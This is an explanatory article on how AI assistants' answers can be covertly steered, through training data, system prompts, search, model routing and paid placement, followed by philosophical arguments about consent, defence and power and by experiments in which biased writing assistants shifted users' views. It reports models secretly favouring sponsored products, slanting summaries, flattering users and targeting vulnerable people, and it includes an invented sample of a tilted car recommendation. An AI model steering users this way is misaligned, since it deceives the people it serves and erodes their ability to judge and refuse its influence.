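# Covert influence by AI systems: consent, defence and the duty to disclose

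## How an AI system's answers can be shaped without the user seeing it

Covert influence means shaping what someone believes or does while hiding the influence, its aim or its source from them. Advertisers, salespeople and governments did this long before computers. It has become a question about AI because huge numbers of people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for information and get one fluent answer instead of a page of links. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. People decide what a model learns from and what instructions it runs under, but users see very little of this.

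The provider is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The deployer puts the model into a product and sets its instructions. A travel site that builds a booking assistant on OpenAI's model is a deployer, while OpenAI is both provider and deployer when it runs ChatGPT. The user reads the output or acts on it. Steering is any deliberate choice by a provider or deployer that pushes answers in a particular direction, whether or not anyone tells the user. Plenty of steering is harmless, such as an instruction to answer in plain English, which most users would ask for.

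Persuasion influences a person through reasons they can see and weigh, while manipulation bypasses or exploits their judgment. Philosophers disagree about whether influence has to be hidden to count as manipulation.

### Where steering can enter

A model first learns from a corpus, a very large body of text taken mostly from the web. The provider chooses what to collect and what to filter out, and the filters can have unintended effects. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of C4, a web corpus. A filter meant to remove harmful content from it also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text.

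Companies with something to sell get into the training corpus simply because people talk about them. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) found that Google search interest was the best predictor of how prominently models recommended a brand, with online conversation second and advertising spending adding little. Models often left out some large, established brands entirely. Brand familiarity probably matters less to someone comparing two quite different cars. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models almost always favoured a familiar brand when the products were otherwise identical, but any difference in quality eliminated the advantage. Users can see almost none of the corpus's influence. Some corpora come with a published datasheet, but providers seldom report how the corpus affected the model.

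A language model trained only on raw text continues sentences. Post-training turns it into an assistant. People or other AI models compare pairs of answers, and the training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. The provider also writes rules for the model to follow, and it controls the whole process. Users mostly cannot see the comparisons. They can sometimes read a behaviour specification, a document in which the provider sets out how its models are meant to behave, but Murray-Rust and colleagues point out that models commonly fail to follow theirs.

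In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, and separately to recommend some and pick one. The most common answer changed in 26 categories. For electric cars, for example, the models named Tesla but picked Hyundai. To trace the change, Parikh examined three open models whose makers had released a copy after each stage of training. The copies trained only on raw text already leaned towards the recommended brands when a sentence read like advice. That lean grew by 11 to 24 percentage points when the models were trained on comparisons showing which of two answers was better. Yet the comparison data held almost no brands. In one set of 260,000 pairs, the preferred answer named the brand the model later picked only three times. So it doesn't look as if anyone deliberately trained these models to favour Hyundai. Parikh suspects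 that the AI models that judged the answers passed on their own biases, but hasn't confirmed this, and all three open models come from one lab.

Changing the system prompt is a much easier way to steer a model than training it. The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the deployer gives the model before the conversation. Providers often add their own instructions beneath the deployer's. *Position is Power* (2025) describes an arrangement in which the provider writes the base instructions and everyone else can only add to them. Users normally see neither set, and some providers forbid the model to reveal the text when asked, although a few publish theirs. Even a mild instruction can change a model's answers. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the system prompt to suggest, but not require, that a booking assistant favour certain airlines. Of 23 models,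 18 then recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it was nearly twice the price of the alternative.

Many assistants also search the web before they answer. The deployer picks the search tool and decides which results reach the model and in what order. Website owners also try to influence the answers, some with pages written specifically to sway language models. The user may see a few cited links but never the results that were left out. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an ebook from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. When a chatbot merely showed the sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions, 26.8% of people chose one, compared with the 20% expected by chance. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade people to choose them, 61.2% did. For ebooks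 at least, wording had a much larger effect than position. An assistant that can search may also answer without doing so. When Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to web search and asked it for a pick in all 42 categories, it never searched.

A product's name also doesn't guarantee that one particular model is answering. With GPT-5, OpenAI put a router behind ChatGPT, a program that switches to a model with deeper reasoning when a question seems to need it (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI then began testing a second switch, which moves sensitive or emotional messages to a stricter model, and The Decoder reported that users were not notified. OpenAI's head of ChatGPT said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). Anthropic tells users when it passes a sensitive request from Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據*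 (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The same report covers less visible changes, such as running a model at lower numerical precision to save money, or updating it under an unchanged name.

Providers do most of this switching to save money or out of caution. But a user who has learned one model's habits may be reading another model's answer, and the label on the screen is the only clue. In August 2026, users disputed the label's accuracy in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), complaining that a small model was answering under a bigger one's name. OpenAI replied that it was looking into it.

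A system can also change the user's request before acting on it. Salvaggio (2023), in *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”*, described how OpenAI had GPT-4 rewrite requests before they reached its image generator DALL-E 3, for instance by replacing a named head of state with "world leader". The system refused some requests openly but altered others without any sign to the user.

Stored memory can also shape answers. Many assistants keep notes about a user from earlier chats and feed them back to the model. The deployer decides what to keep and how to use it. Some products let the user read and delete the notes, which helps, but the user still can't see how a note changed a given answer. The nearest experimental evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who put clues about a traveller's wealth in the request rather than in stored memory. Models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight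 to well-off travellers 64% of the time and to poorer ones 49% of the time. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 74% and 27%. Models can also single out vulnerable users, which may seem worse than charging the rich more. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) cites earlier work in which a model behaved properly with most users but steered those who seemed vulnerable.

Paid placement mostly works through the other routes. An advertiser pays the deployer to change the system prompt or the ranking, or to put an ad in a box beside the answer. The user sees a label if the deployer adds one. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) dates advertising in Google's AI Overviews on desktop to May 2025 and the first ads in ChatGPT to January 2026.

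### Two cars and one hidden instruction

Suppose a family with small children, a long commute and a tight budget asks a car site's assistant whether to buy an Alder or a Birch. Both cars are invented. The facts are these:

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Price | £24,000 | £27,000 |
| Miles per gallon | 50 | 46 |
| Boot | 380 litres | 450 litres |
| Warranty | 5 years | 7 years |

With no special instruction, the assistant might answer like this:

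> The Alder suits you better. It costs £24,000 against £27,000 for the Birch, and it does 50 miles to the gallon against 46, which matters on a long commute. The Birch has a bigger boot (450 litres against 380) and a longer warranty (seven years against five). If you often carry a pushchair and luggage, the Birch may be worth the extra money.

Now the deployer adds one line to the system prompt, asking the assistant to encourage interest in the Birch:

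> For a family with small children, the Birch is well worth a look. You get a 450-litre boot and a full seven years of warranty for just £3,000 more (£27,000 against £24,000). Fuel economy is close, at 46 and 50 miles to the gallon. The Alder is a sensible basic choice, but its boot is smaller at 380 litres and its warranty stops after five years, so you may want to check that it will take a pushchair.

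Both answers give all eight figures correctly, so a fact-checker would pass both. But the second answer opens with the Birch's strengths, puts "just" before the price difference, calls the fuel figures close, and adds a warning about the Alder. These choices lead the family to favour the Birch instead of the Alder, though none of them involves a false statement.

Models can slant a summary while keeping nearly all the unfavourable facts. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested twelve models on 160 scenarios, each with six facts about something like an insurance plan or an investment fund, three in its favour and three against. Each model summarised the facts once under a neutral instruction and once under an instruction that gave an institution's goal, such as more enrolments. The unfavourable facts appeared 99.6% of the time under the first instruction and 98.5% under the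 second. But under the second, all twelve models moved favourable facts towards the front (a statistically significant shift in eleven) and tilted the wording towards the institution's goal. In one printed example, a yearly maximum of $8,900 became "just $8,900". The same answer also claimed, without support in the facts, that a restriction in the plan kept premiums low, so models don't reliably stick to true statements.

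Such a tilt does not necessarily mislead readers. Two annotators compared pairs of summaries without knowing which one was goal-driven. For the 25 pairs with the strongest measured tilt, they judged the goal-driven version rosier than the facts supported 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the 25 pairs with the weakest tilt. The annotators therefore found many of the tilted summaries reasonably fair, but they had all six facts in front of them, which a car buyer usually doesn't.

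A chatbot may influence a user's choice more by how it describes the alternatives than by how it praises the sponsored product. In the ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people's choice of a sponsored book was most strongly associated with the chatbot adding caveats to the other books, followed by describing them without enthusiasm. These are correlations, since the experiment did not control which tactics the models used.

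An assistant can also steer a user through the questions it asks before recommending anything. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) models an assistant with a private objective. Each question splits the remaining options into groups, and the user picks the group with the highest average value. Suppose four cars are worth 10, 0, 6 and 5 to a buyer, and the assistant asks an ordinary question such as "hatchback or estate?" If the first two cars are hatchbacks and the last two are estates, the averages are 5 and 5.5, so the buyer chooses estates and rules out the car worth 10.

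The assistant in this model doesn't know the buyer's tastes, so it can't always find the right split. Its best policy is a randomised one that suggests options one at a time until the user accepts. This policy falls short of an assistant that knew everything by at most 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of options, so the maximum shortfall shrinks as options are added. Banchio, writing for Bocconi University, concludes that this is awkward for people who want transparent algorithms, because an assistant that always follows the same order steers badly and an effective one will vary it.

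### Four things that can be hidden

The family reading the second answer could be in the dark about any of the following:

1. that an AI is speaking at all;
2. that influence is present, meaning that something is pushing the answer in a direction;
3. whose aim the influence serves;
4. the technique, meaning how the answer does its work.

Telling someone one of these facts doesn't tell them the rest. A notice that "you are chatting with an AI assistant" doesn't disclose whether someone is influencing its answers, who that is, or what they want. A "Sponsored" tag on the Birch shows that there is influence, but perhaps not who paid for it. If the site published its system prompt, the family could also learn the aim.

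The instructions in the JANUS experiment named a goal but not how to pursue it, and the models came up with the reordering and the soft wording themselves. Someone who read the instructions in full would still have to examine the answer sentence by sentence to notice how they had affected it.

### Slants that nobody chose

The Birch answer is slanted because a deployer wanted it to be, but answers can also be slanted without anyone intending it. The best-known case is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users and flatter them. People compare answers during post-training, and they like to hear that they are right, so the training rewards agreement as well as accuracy. OpenAI had to withdraw one version of its GPT-4o model because of sycophancy; Srivastav and colleagues recount that it endorsed hugging a cactus, among other ideas. Even if the Birch's maker has paid nothing, a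 buyer who tells such a model that they already love the Birch will hear good things about it.

Training for commercial results can also slant a model's answers. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) compared sales pitches for the same case from models before and after they were trained to win over audiences. The original model's pitch made no claims about the material. After one kind of training, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after another it called the case silicone, though the product description never did.

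Instructions can reduce a bias that nobody chose without making the model more open about it. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values affect their answers, found that the system prompt Anthropic publishes for claude.ai cut the bias on one task by more than half in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The models were no more open about the remaining bias in their written reasoning.

Whether a slant was chosen affects what anyone can ask of a company. A deployer can disclose an instruction it wrote, but someone has to look for unnoticed preferences before the deployer can disclose them. An unchosen slant becomes a chosen one when a provider finds it and keeps it because users come back more often.

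Deliberate self-promotion and an unintended habit can look the same from outside. When Parikh asked models to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, and other companies' models named it in 15%. Someone may have trained Anthropic's models to promote Claude, but they could as easily name it first because they have learned that it is their own name. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did, which makes a general policy of self-promotion less plausible.

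## Why hidden influence is said to wrong people: consent, defence and power

Suppose the family buys the Birch and likes it. It cost £3,000 more than the Alder, but the pushchair fits in the boot and nothing goes wrong. It isn't obvious that the car site wronged them, because it gave them correct figures and they made up their own minds.

Critics of hidden steering give three reasons for thinking it wronged the family: they never agreed to it, they had no chance to defend themselves against it, and the site has a power over them that nobody checks. Much of the groundwork is in *Online Manipulation* by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), which defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. They wrote before chatbots were common, with targeted advertising and Uber's messages to its drivers in mind, so applying their account to AI assistants takes some extra steps.

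### Consent

The first argument runs like this:

1. Shaping someone's decision in a way that they cannot weigh for themselves requires their consent.
2. Consent is valid only if the person understands what they are agreeing to.
3. A user who doesn't know about a hidden aim cannot understand it, and so cannot agree to it.
4. So hidden steering goes ahead without valid consent, and it wrongs the user.

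Premise 1 doesn't apply to ordinary persuasion. If a friend argues for the Birch, the family can accept or reject each reason as they hear it, so the friend doesn't need permission first.

But the premise is too strong if taken literally. Shops choose their music and lighting without asking customers, and few people think a job candidate in a smart suit wrongs the interviewer. The premise is more plausible where one person relies on another for advice, as a patient relies on a doctor. A family on a car dealer's website expects some salesmanship, but if they ask a general-purpose assistant, they probably assume that nobody behind it cares which car they buy. So the consent argument is stronger against hidden steering by the general-purpose assistant than on the dealer's site.

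Users who accept terms of service saying that answers may reflect commercial relationships haven't thereby consented to a particular hidden influence, though a company might argue that they have. The clause doesn't tell them about the Birch, who is paying, or how the assistant will word its answer. People consent to something as it was described to them, so a patient who agreed to "treatment" hasn't thereby agreed to surgery. A longer clause wouldn't help much. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) points to a known dilemma, the "transparency paradox": a short notice leaves out what people need to know, and a thorough one overwhelms them. The deployer can also change the system prompt after the user agrees. And if the user can't take the service without the steering, the agreement isn't very free.

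People can sometimes agree in advance to influence that they won't notice. Suppose a woman who wants to drink less asks an assistant to discourage her over the coming months without telling her when it is doing so, because she knows she would argue back. She won't notice the technique, but she chose the aim, knows who is pursuing it and can call it off. Psychologists sometimes get similar consent from volunteers, who agree that the researchers may mislead them about some detail and explain it afterwards. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, mentions health assistants that people might willingly adopt even though the assistants use manipulative tactics, and leaves open whether willing adoption makes the tactics acceptable.

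Susser and colleagues hold that manipulating people harms them even when it leads them to ends they chose themselves. They ask the reader to imagine a person who loses a lifelong bad habit one day for no apparent reason. That person would be glad, but also confused and suspicious about the cause. This worry applies much less to the woman who asked for help with her drinking, because she would know the cause.

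Advance consent works badly when the aim of the influence is hidden. A user who lets a company steer her towards whatever it likes may have a reason to agree, such as getting the service free, but she can't judge what she is giving up. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) describes manipulation as a system secretly working towards a goal that its users never agreed to and wouldn't think to look for.

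If that is right, users can consent to a technique they won't see, but they must know its aim. The most important things to disclose are therefore whose aim the assistant serves and what that aim is. Telling the family that they are talking to an AI does not make the Birch instruction consensual. Even full disclosure isn't enough for consent, because the family also needs a way to refuse, such as a switch that turns the promotion off or a rival site that doesn't promote anything.

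### Defence

Someone who rejects the whole idea that influence needs permission might still accept the second argument:

1. People protect themselves against unwelcome influence by discounting it, questioning it or avoiding its source.
2. They can do this only when they recognise the influence.
3. Hiding the influence takes this protection away.
4. It is wrong to take away someone's protection against an influence that they might reject.

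Susser and colleagues illustrate the point with two stories about someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In the first, friends tempt him with the finest martinis. In the second, other friends know that he worries about his weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them. He reads the articles and decides not to drink, unaware that his friends planned it. The second group did him more good, but Susser and colleagues argue that only the second group manipulated him. In the first story, he could see what his friends were doing, weigh it and "attempt to mount defenses against it".

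*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994), from marketing research, describes how such defences work. According to the model, people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics, mostly from everyday life, and use that knowledge to cope with attempts to persuade them. Recognising a tactic changes what the message means to them. For example, a compliment on your taste sounds different when you remember that the salesperson earns a commission. In the model, people also draw on what they know about the topic and the particular persuader.

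The family is short of all three kinds of knowledge. They asked the assistant because they don't know much about cars, and they don't know that the site wants to sell the Birch. Most adults have learned what "last one in stock" is for, but far fewer have learned that an assistant can steer them by the order it gives the facts in. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe persuasion knowledge as literacy in common marketing tactics, together with assumptions about marketers' goals. Chatbots' tactics aren't common knowledge yet, though people may well learn them in time.

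Learning about a tactic helps people resist it. For example, asking people whether they intend to do something can change whether they do it, but this effect weakens when people learn about it. This matters for assistants that ask questions before making recommendations.

But a company can also exploit what people have learned. *Invisible Influence* (Susser, 2019) retells a case that Ryan Calo and Alex Rosenblat described. Uber's app used to show drivers a map coloured by demand, with the exact extra pay in each area. In October 2015 Uber removed the figures but kept the colours. Drivers who had learned to follow the colours could still drive to a red area, but they no longer knew what they would earn there.

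Premise 2 needs weakening, because people can protect themselves against influence they haven't spotted. The family could read independent reviews, ask a second assistant or test-drive both cars. These precautions work against a hidden instruction as well as an open one. But they take time, and people often ask an assistant to avoid that work. Checking the figures in the Birch answer wouldn't be enough, since they are correct. A person who treats every answer as a possible sales pitch will also discount honest advice. So hiding influence makes defence harder but not impossible, which still seems enough to support a complaint.

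Recognising a persuasion tactic doesn't always lead people to resist it, either. Isaac and Grayson (2017), in *Beyond Skepticism*, found that when a seller uses a credible tactic, drawing on what they know about persuasion can lead consumers to judge the seller and the product more favourably. So a drop in sales would be the wrong measure of whether a disclosure works. If the family learns about the Birch instruction, thinks it over and buys the Birch anyway, they have still had the chance to defend themselves.

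To give people that chance, a disclosure has to be specific and arrive while they are still deciding. Susser and colleagues argue that telling people they are being manipulated won't neutralise the effect unless they also know who is doing it, how and why. A notice to the family might say that the site earns more on the Birch and has asked its assistant to encourage interest in it. The family could then reread the answer with that in mind. The experiments described later test whether people use such warnings.

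Klenk warns against putting so much weight on whether people notice the influence. If the problem with hidden influence is that people fail to notice it, the obvious remedy is to teach them to notice more, which leaves victims to protect themselves even though a regulator could have stopped the company.

### Power

The person who writes a system prompt knows the aim, can choose the technique, and may have notes on the user, who usually knows none of this. A salesperson also knows more than the customer but talks to one customer at a time, whereas editing one line of a system prompt changes the answers every user gets.

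In the first version of *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav and colleagues warn that hidden intentions, their term for covert patterns of goal-directed behaviour in a model, risk reinforcing "the imbalance of influence between model designers and end-users". They take the imbalance for granted in their introduction, and political philosophers have done more to explain why such an imbalance would be wrong.

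The best-known account is Philip Pettit's, in *Republicanism* (1997). On this view one person dominates another when they can interfere in the other's choices at will, without anything forcing them to take the other's interests into account. Interference includes coercion, but also manipulation, such as secretly shaping what people believe or want. Applied to AI, the argument goes:

1. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices and nothing forces it to respect the other's interests.
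2. Whoever controls an AI assistant can steer its users' choices without their noticing.
3. Little forces that party to steer in the users' interests.
4. So the users are dominated, even if nobody ever steers them.
5. Domination wrongs people whether or not anyone uses the power.

Premise 5 is the surprising one. Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master never gives an unwelcome order, so nobody interferes with the slave. But the slave lives well only while the master's good mood lasts, and has strong reason to keep the master happy. Pettit thinks it absurd to call such a person free.

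The analogy fits AI users only in part. Users don't flatter OpenAI to get an honest answer about cars, but they do depend on the company's goodwill. A provider whose AI now answers honestly could change its instructions at any time, and users would trust the new answers as much as the old ones.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a more traditional view of freedom, reply that the likelihood of interference is what matters. A master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away almost no freedom. If they are right, an AI company's unused power counts as a risk, and its importance depends on how large that risk is. Susser gives some reasons to think it isn't small. The designers of these systems often have interests that compete with those of their users. They can also expect to get away with acting on those interests, and he quotes the passage in Plato's *Republic* about a man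 who could make himself invisible and would be thought a fool not to take advantage of it. Large teams build the systems, so perhaps no single person feels responsible for the result.

A more practical objection is that users, unlike slaves, can leave. But competition puts much less pressure on a company to fix a fault that customers can't see than to fix a slow or rude assistant. Someone who doesn't know about the Birch instruction has no reason to switch sites, and the commission may even let the site undercut its honest rivals.

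Doctors, teachers and newspaper editors also have power over what people believe, and it would be odd to say that they dominate everyone who listens to them. Pettit answers that power is a problem when it is unchecked. Doctors can lose their licences, and patients can sue them. AI companies face some checks too, including consumer law, journalists, employees who leak and researchers who test the models. So premise 3 will be truer of some companies and countries than of others.

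A large audience can also make hidden influence easier to detect. When an instruction reaches millions of people, any of them might notice something odd, and they can compare what they saw. This works only if they all see roughly the same thing. Susser imagines a cafeteria that rearranges its food for each person who walks in. People there could learn little by looking at a neighbour's tray, and users of an assistant that tailors its answers are in the same position.

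Disclosure answers this argument less fully than the other two, because a master who announces his plans still has power over the people under him. Ending the domination requires regulators, courts or auditors with the power to stop the company or penalise it. Disclosure is still a necessary first step, since they can't check influence that is hidden from them.

Susser wants companies to disclose that they are using such tools, what outcomes they intend and how the tools achieve them. He also wants them to have a duty of care, based on Robert Goodin's principle that if someone's interests are vulnerable to your choices, you have a special responsibility to protect them. Companies would have to build systems that "beyond any doubt advance users' interests". Hardly any shop or newspaper could meet that standard, and it is hard to see how an assistant funded by advertisers could. A weaker duty,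 such as not steering users against their own interests, would address much of what worries him.

### The publicity test

Another test of hidden influence is whether the influencer could defend it openly. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), required a society's governing principles to be ones that all its members could know about and still accept. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein adapted this idea in *Nudge* (2008), their case for improving people's choices through small changes in how options appear. In their version, a government should not adopt a policy that it could not or would not defend publicly to its own citizens. The same test can apply to companies.

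It sorts many AI cases well. A deployer could comfortably tell users that it has asked its assistant for short answers in plain English. The car site would find it harder to tell the family that it has asked its assistant to push the Birch because it makes more money on that car.

But a company can apply the test privately, decide that it has passed, and publish nothing. It can also choose a flattering description. "We help families find the right car" is easy to defend, and someone at the car site may sincerely believe that it describes the Birch instruction. The test is much stricter if the company has to defend the exact words of the instruction, and stricter still if it has to publish them.

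Thaler and Sunstein don't think openness is always enough. They object to subliminal advertising against problems such as heavy drinking even when the government announces the campaign, because people can't see the messages and so can't monitor what the government is doing. This objection is weaker for the woman who asked an assistant to discourage her drinking because, unlike the citizens, she asked for the influence and can switch it off.

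### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Many philosophers think manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, though the discussion so far has treated the two together, as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum do. Klenk gives the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies. Buyers may know what the agent is doing and still be influenced by it. Similarly, victims of a "roach motel", a subscription that is easy to start and exhausting to cancel, often see exactly what the company is doing.

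Robert Noggle offered a similar case of open manipulation, Satan's temptation of Christ, and Moti Gorin described an employee who openly tries to get a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to relapse. Susser and colleagues reply that if the target can't resist the temptation, he has been coerced, and that if he can resist it but doesn't, he has acted on bad reasons but the decision is still his.

This doesn't fit the roach motel very well. A customer who gives up on the sixth screen does so because she is tired, not because she was forced to or accepted a bad reason for staying. Susser and colleagues say elsewhere that some designs of this sort inconvenience people openly and don't amount to manipulation. That keeps their definition consistent, but it looks more like a choice about how to use the word "manipulation" than a finding about the case.

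Klenk proposes a different test, under which influence is manipulative when the influencer chooses a method because it works and is indifferent to whether it shows people good reasons. On this view, a deployer that tries a thousand phrasings and automatically keeps the one that sells the most cars manipulates its customers, even if it never meant to trick anybody and even if it explains the policy at the top of the page. Klenk admits that generative AI might then turn out to be manipulative by nature, a drawback because it would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses of the technology.

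The arguments about consent, defence and power count against hidden influence whatever it is called, so they don't depend on who is right in this dispute. But the dispute does matter for disclosure. If Susser and his colleagues are right, fully disclosing manipulation ends it. If Klenk is right, an assistant could announce its aim and still wear down a lonely or tired user. Klenk's examples seem convincing enough that disclosure shouldn't count as permission to use any tactic.

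Sunstein used the graphic warnings on cigarette packets to ask what exactly has to be visible, and whether a government must also explain the psychology that makes the pictures work. Susser and colleagues think it need not, because smokers can easily guess that health officials put the pictures there to inform and disgust them. But if the alcohol industry had bribed the officials, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers, the public would have been relying on a false assumption and would rightly feel manipulated. On this view, influence is hidden in the sense that matters when it violates an assumption people can usually rely on.

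This is a useful standard for AI because it doesn't require users to understand how a language model works. It also explains why the same instruction could be worse in a general assistant than on a dealer's site. One awkward result is that companies could make steering acceptable simply by making it normal. If they steer their assistants for long enough, users will come to expect it, and there will be no assumption left to defeat.

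### Nudges and other well-meant steering

A nudge changes how people choose by changing how the options appear, without forbidding anything or altering the costs very much. Thaler and Sunstein's favourite example is a cafeteria that puts the healthier food at eye level, where people are more likely to reach for it. Part of their defence is that some influence is unavoidable. Something has to go at eye level, so it may as well be something good for people. An assistant likewise has to mention one of the two cars first. (The related objection that no AI system has a neutral baseline comes up later, with the US proposal on undisclosed steering.)

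Some effect on the family is therefore unavoidable, but the site didn't have to choose the most profitable one or keep quiet about its choice. It could have put the cheaper car first and said so.

Susser and colleagues call a nudge manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness. Nutrition labels are not manipulative, because people understand their purpose and think more carefully as a result. A message from the state of Minnesota is less clear. The state truthfully told citizens that 90% of Minnesotans pay their taxes, in order to get the other 10% to pay. The message's purpose may have been hidden, depending on the wording. Susser and colleagues think even the cafeteria nudge is plausibly manipulative, since it works outside people's awareness. They add that it may still be justified, because a benefit can outweigh the harm to a person's autonomy, meaning their capacity to make decisions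 for their own reasons. The clearest case is when manipulating someone is the only way to save their life.

Shen and colleagues also allow that hidden aims can be good. They imagine a user who tells a chatbot that she feels alone and has nobody to talk to. A model with a harmful hidden aim might encourage her to depend on it, while a model with a "prosocial" one might offer real support and leave her freer to run her own life. She hasn't consented to either aim, but she would very probably agree to the prosocial one if asked, and hardly anyone would agree to the harmful one.

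Anyone who defends hidden steering for people's own good can therefore be asked why users aren't told about it, if they would agree to it. Sometimes there is a good reason. Nudges tend to work better when people don't notice them, and an assistant that gently steers a suicidal user towards help would do no good by stopping to explain its technique. Even then, the provider can publish the general policy. Publishing the Birch instruction, however, would give the family a reason to look harder at the Alder.

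### Being wronged without being harmed

People can be wronged without losing anything, so even the contented family may have grounds for complaint. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein gives the example of an intruder who naps in your bed while you are out and leaves everything as he found it. You are no worse off, but he had no right to be there.

Susser and colleagues similarly hold that a manipulator interferes with how someone decides, even if the decision would have been the same otherwise. They quote T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even though a decorator might do it better. So the family could complain about the hidden instruction even if they would have bought the Birch anyway. Susser and colleagues call this a harm to autonomy where others would call it a wrong, but the practical conclusion is much the same.

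In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue that people can be manipulated without losing their autonomy. They imagine an app called Breakthrough, which reminds its users of their goals, points out where social pressure has shaped them, and encourages users to think again. A keen user named Cordula drops several old friends and starts training for a triathlon. She has thought about these choices and stands by them, so she is autonomous by the usual philosophical tests. Yet Klenk and Hancock feel that the app has too much sway over her and manipulates her. They conclude that researchers need to test whether online technology reduces autonomy, rather than infer it from a definition.

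The example isn't decisive, because Cordula knows what the app is for and uses it for that reason. On the hidden-influence account, it isn't clear that anyone has manipulated her. Their more general point is harder to answer. Whenever someone endorses a choice, one can ask where the endorsement came from, and then where that came from, and nobody can trace all of it. An account of autonomy that required people to see every influence on them would leave nobody autonomous. Susser and colleagues require only that people could, on reflection, give a rough account of their reasons and stand by it. The family would fail even this test if they explained their choice by saying that a disinterested adviser had recommended the Birch.

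A lot of hidden influence neither harms nor wrongs anyone. The family would not mind finding out, for example, that the site had asked its assistant to be polite and keep its answers short. The stakes also matter. Susser and colleagues note that people tolerate more outside influence on what they buy than on how they vote, and US regulation follows the same pattern.

Whether users feel manipulated is poor evidence in such cases. *When AI shapes our choices without us noticing*, a post about an academic paper on AI and autonomy, describes what its author calls the autonomy paradox, in which personalised options make people feel more in control while also guiding what they choose. People then take full responsibility for decisions that a designer helped to shape. If the Birch turns out to be a bad buy, the family will probably blame themselves.

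Susser and colleagues suggest looking at the influencer instead. It is hard to prove that a hidden instruction changed a particular family's mind, but easier to find out whether a company tried to hide what it was doing, whether it meant to exploit a weakness, and how closely it targeted the people concerned. An investigator with the car site's system prompt could answer much of that without meeting the family.

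## Writing assistants that changed what writers believed

Nobody can rerun the family's decision without the hidden instruction to see whether they would still have bought the Alder. But researchers can test whether a slanted assistant changes people's views by giving it to some people and not others, then comparing what the two groups think. A team based mainly at Cornell University has done this with autocomplete, the feature in Gmail and many word processors that offers to finish a sentence as someone types it. Autocomplete offers people words to use as their own rather than advice.

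Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad for society. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved opinion the other way. Both shifts were about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), which researchers usually call a small effect.

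The team didn't ask participants for their opinions beforehand, because stating an opinion might have made them feel committed to it. So the team could compare groups but couldn't reliably track how any one person's opinion changed.

### The 2026 experiments

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch, Naaman and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total for *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They preregistered both experiments, meaning that they recorded their plans in advance.

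*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant running on GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. It suggested phrases of about 24 words as they typed, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. A third group had no assistant but read a list of AI-written arguments for testing before writing. Everyone then took a survey that mixed questions about testing with unrelated ones to disguise the study's purpose.

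On a five-point scale, people who used the assistant were nearly half a point more favourable to testing than people who wrote alone. This is equivalent to about half of them moving one step, such as from "not sure" to mild agreement.

In the second experiment, the team measured people's opinions weeks before they wrote, to track how each person's views changed. Each of the 1,097 participants wrote about one of four topics. The assistant, which ran on GPT-4, made suggestions that leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on fracking and voting rights for felons, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. For example, someone who began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view" might see a suggestion that it should be illegal because the Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. People's opinions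 moved towards the suggested positions, while the control group's did not.

In the 2023 study, two assistants moved opinions on the same question in opposite directions. Even if using any assistant makes people warm to whatever they are writing about, that wouldn't explain this result.

### Writing the arguments and reading them

People who read the list of arguments shifted less than people who wrote with the assistant, even though the arguments were similar. This suggests that the assistant didn't just tell people things they hadn't thought of, since the list should then have worked about as well.

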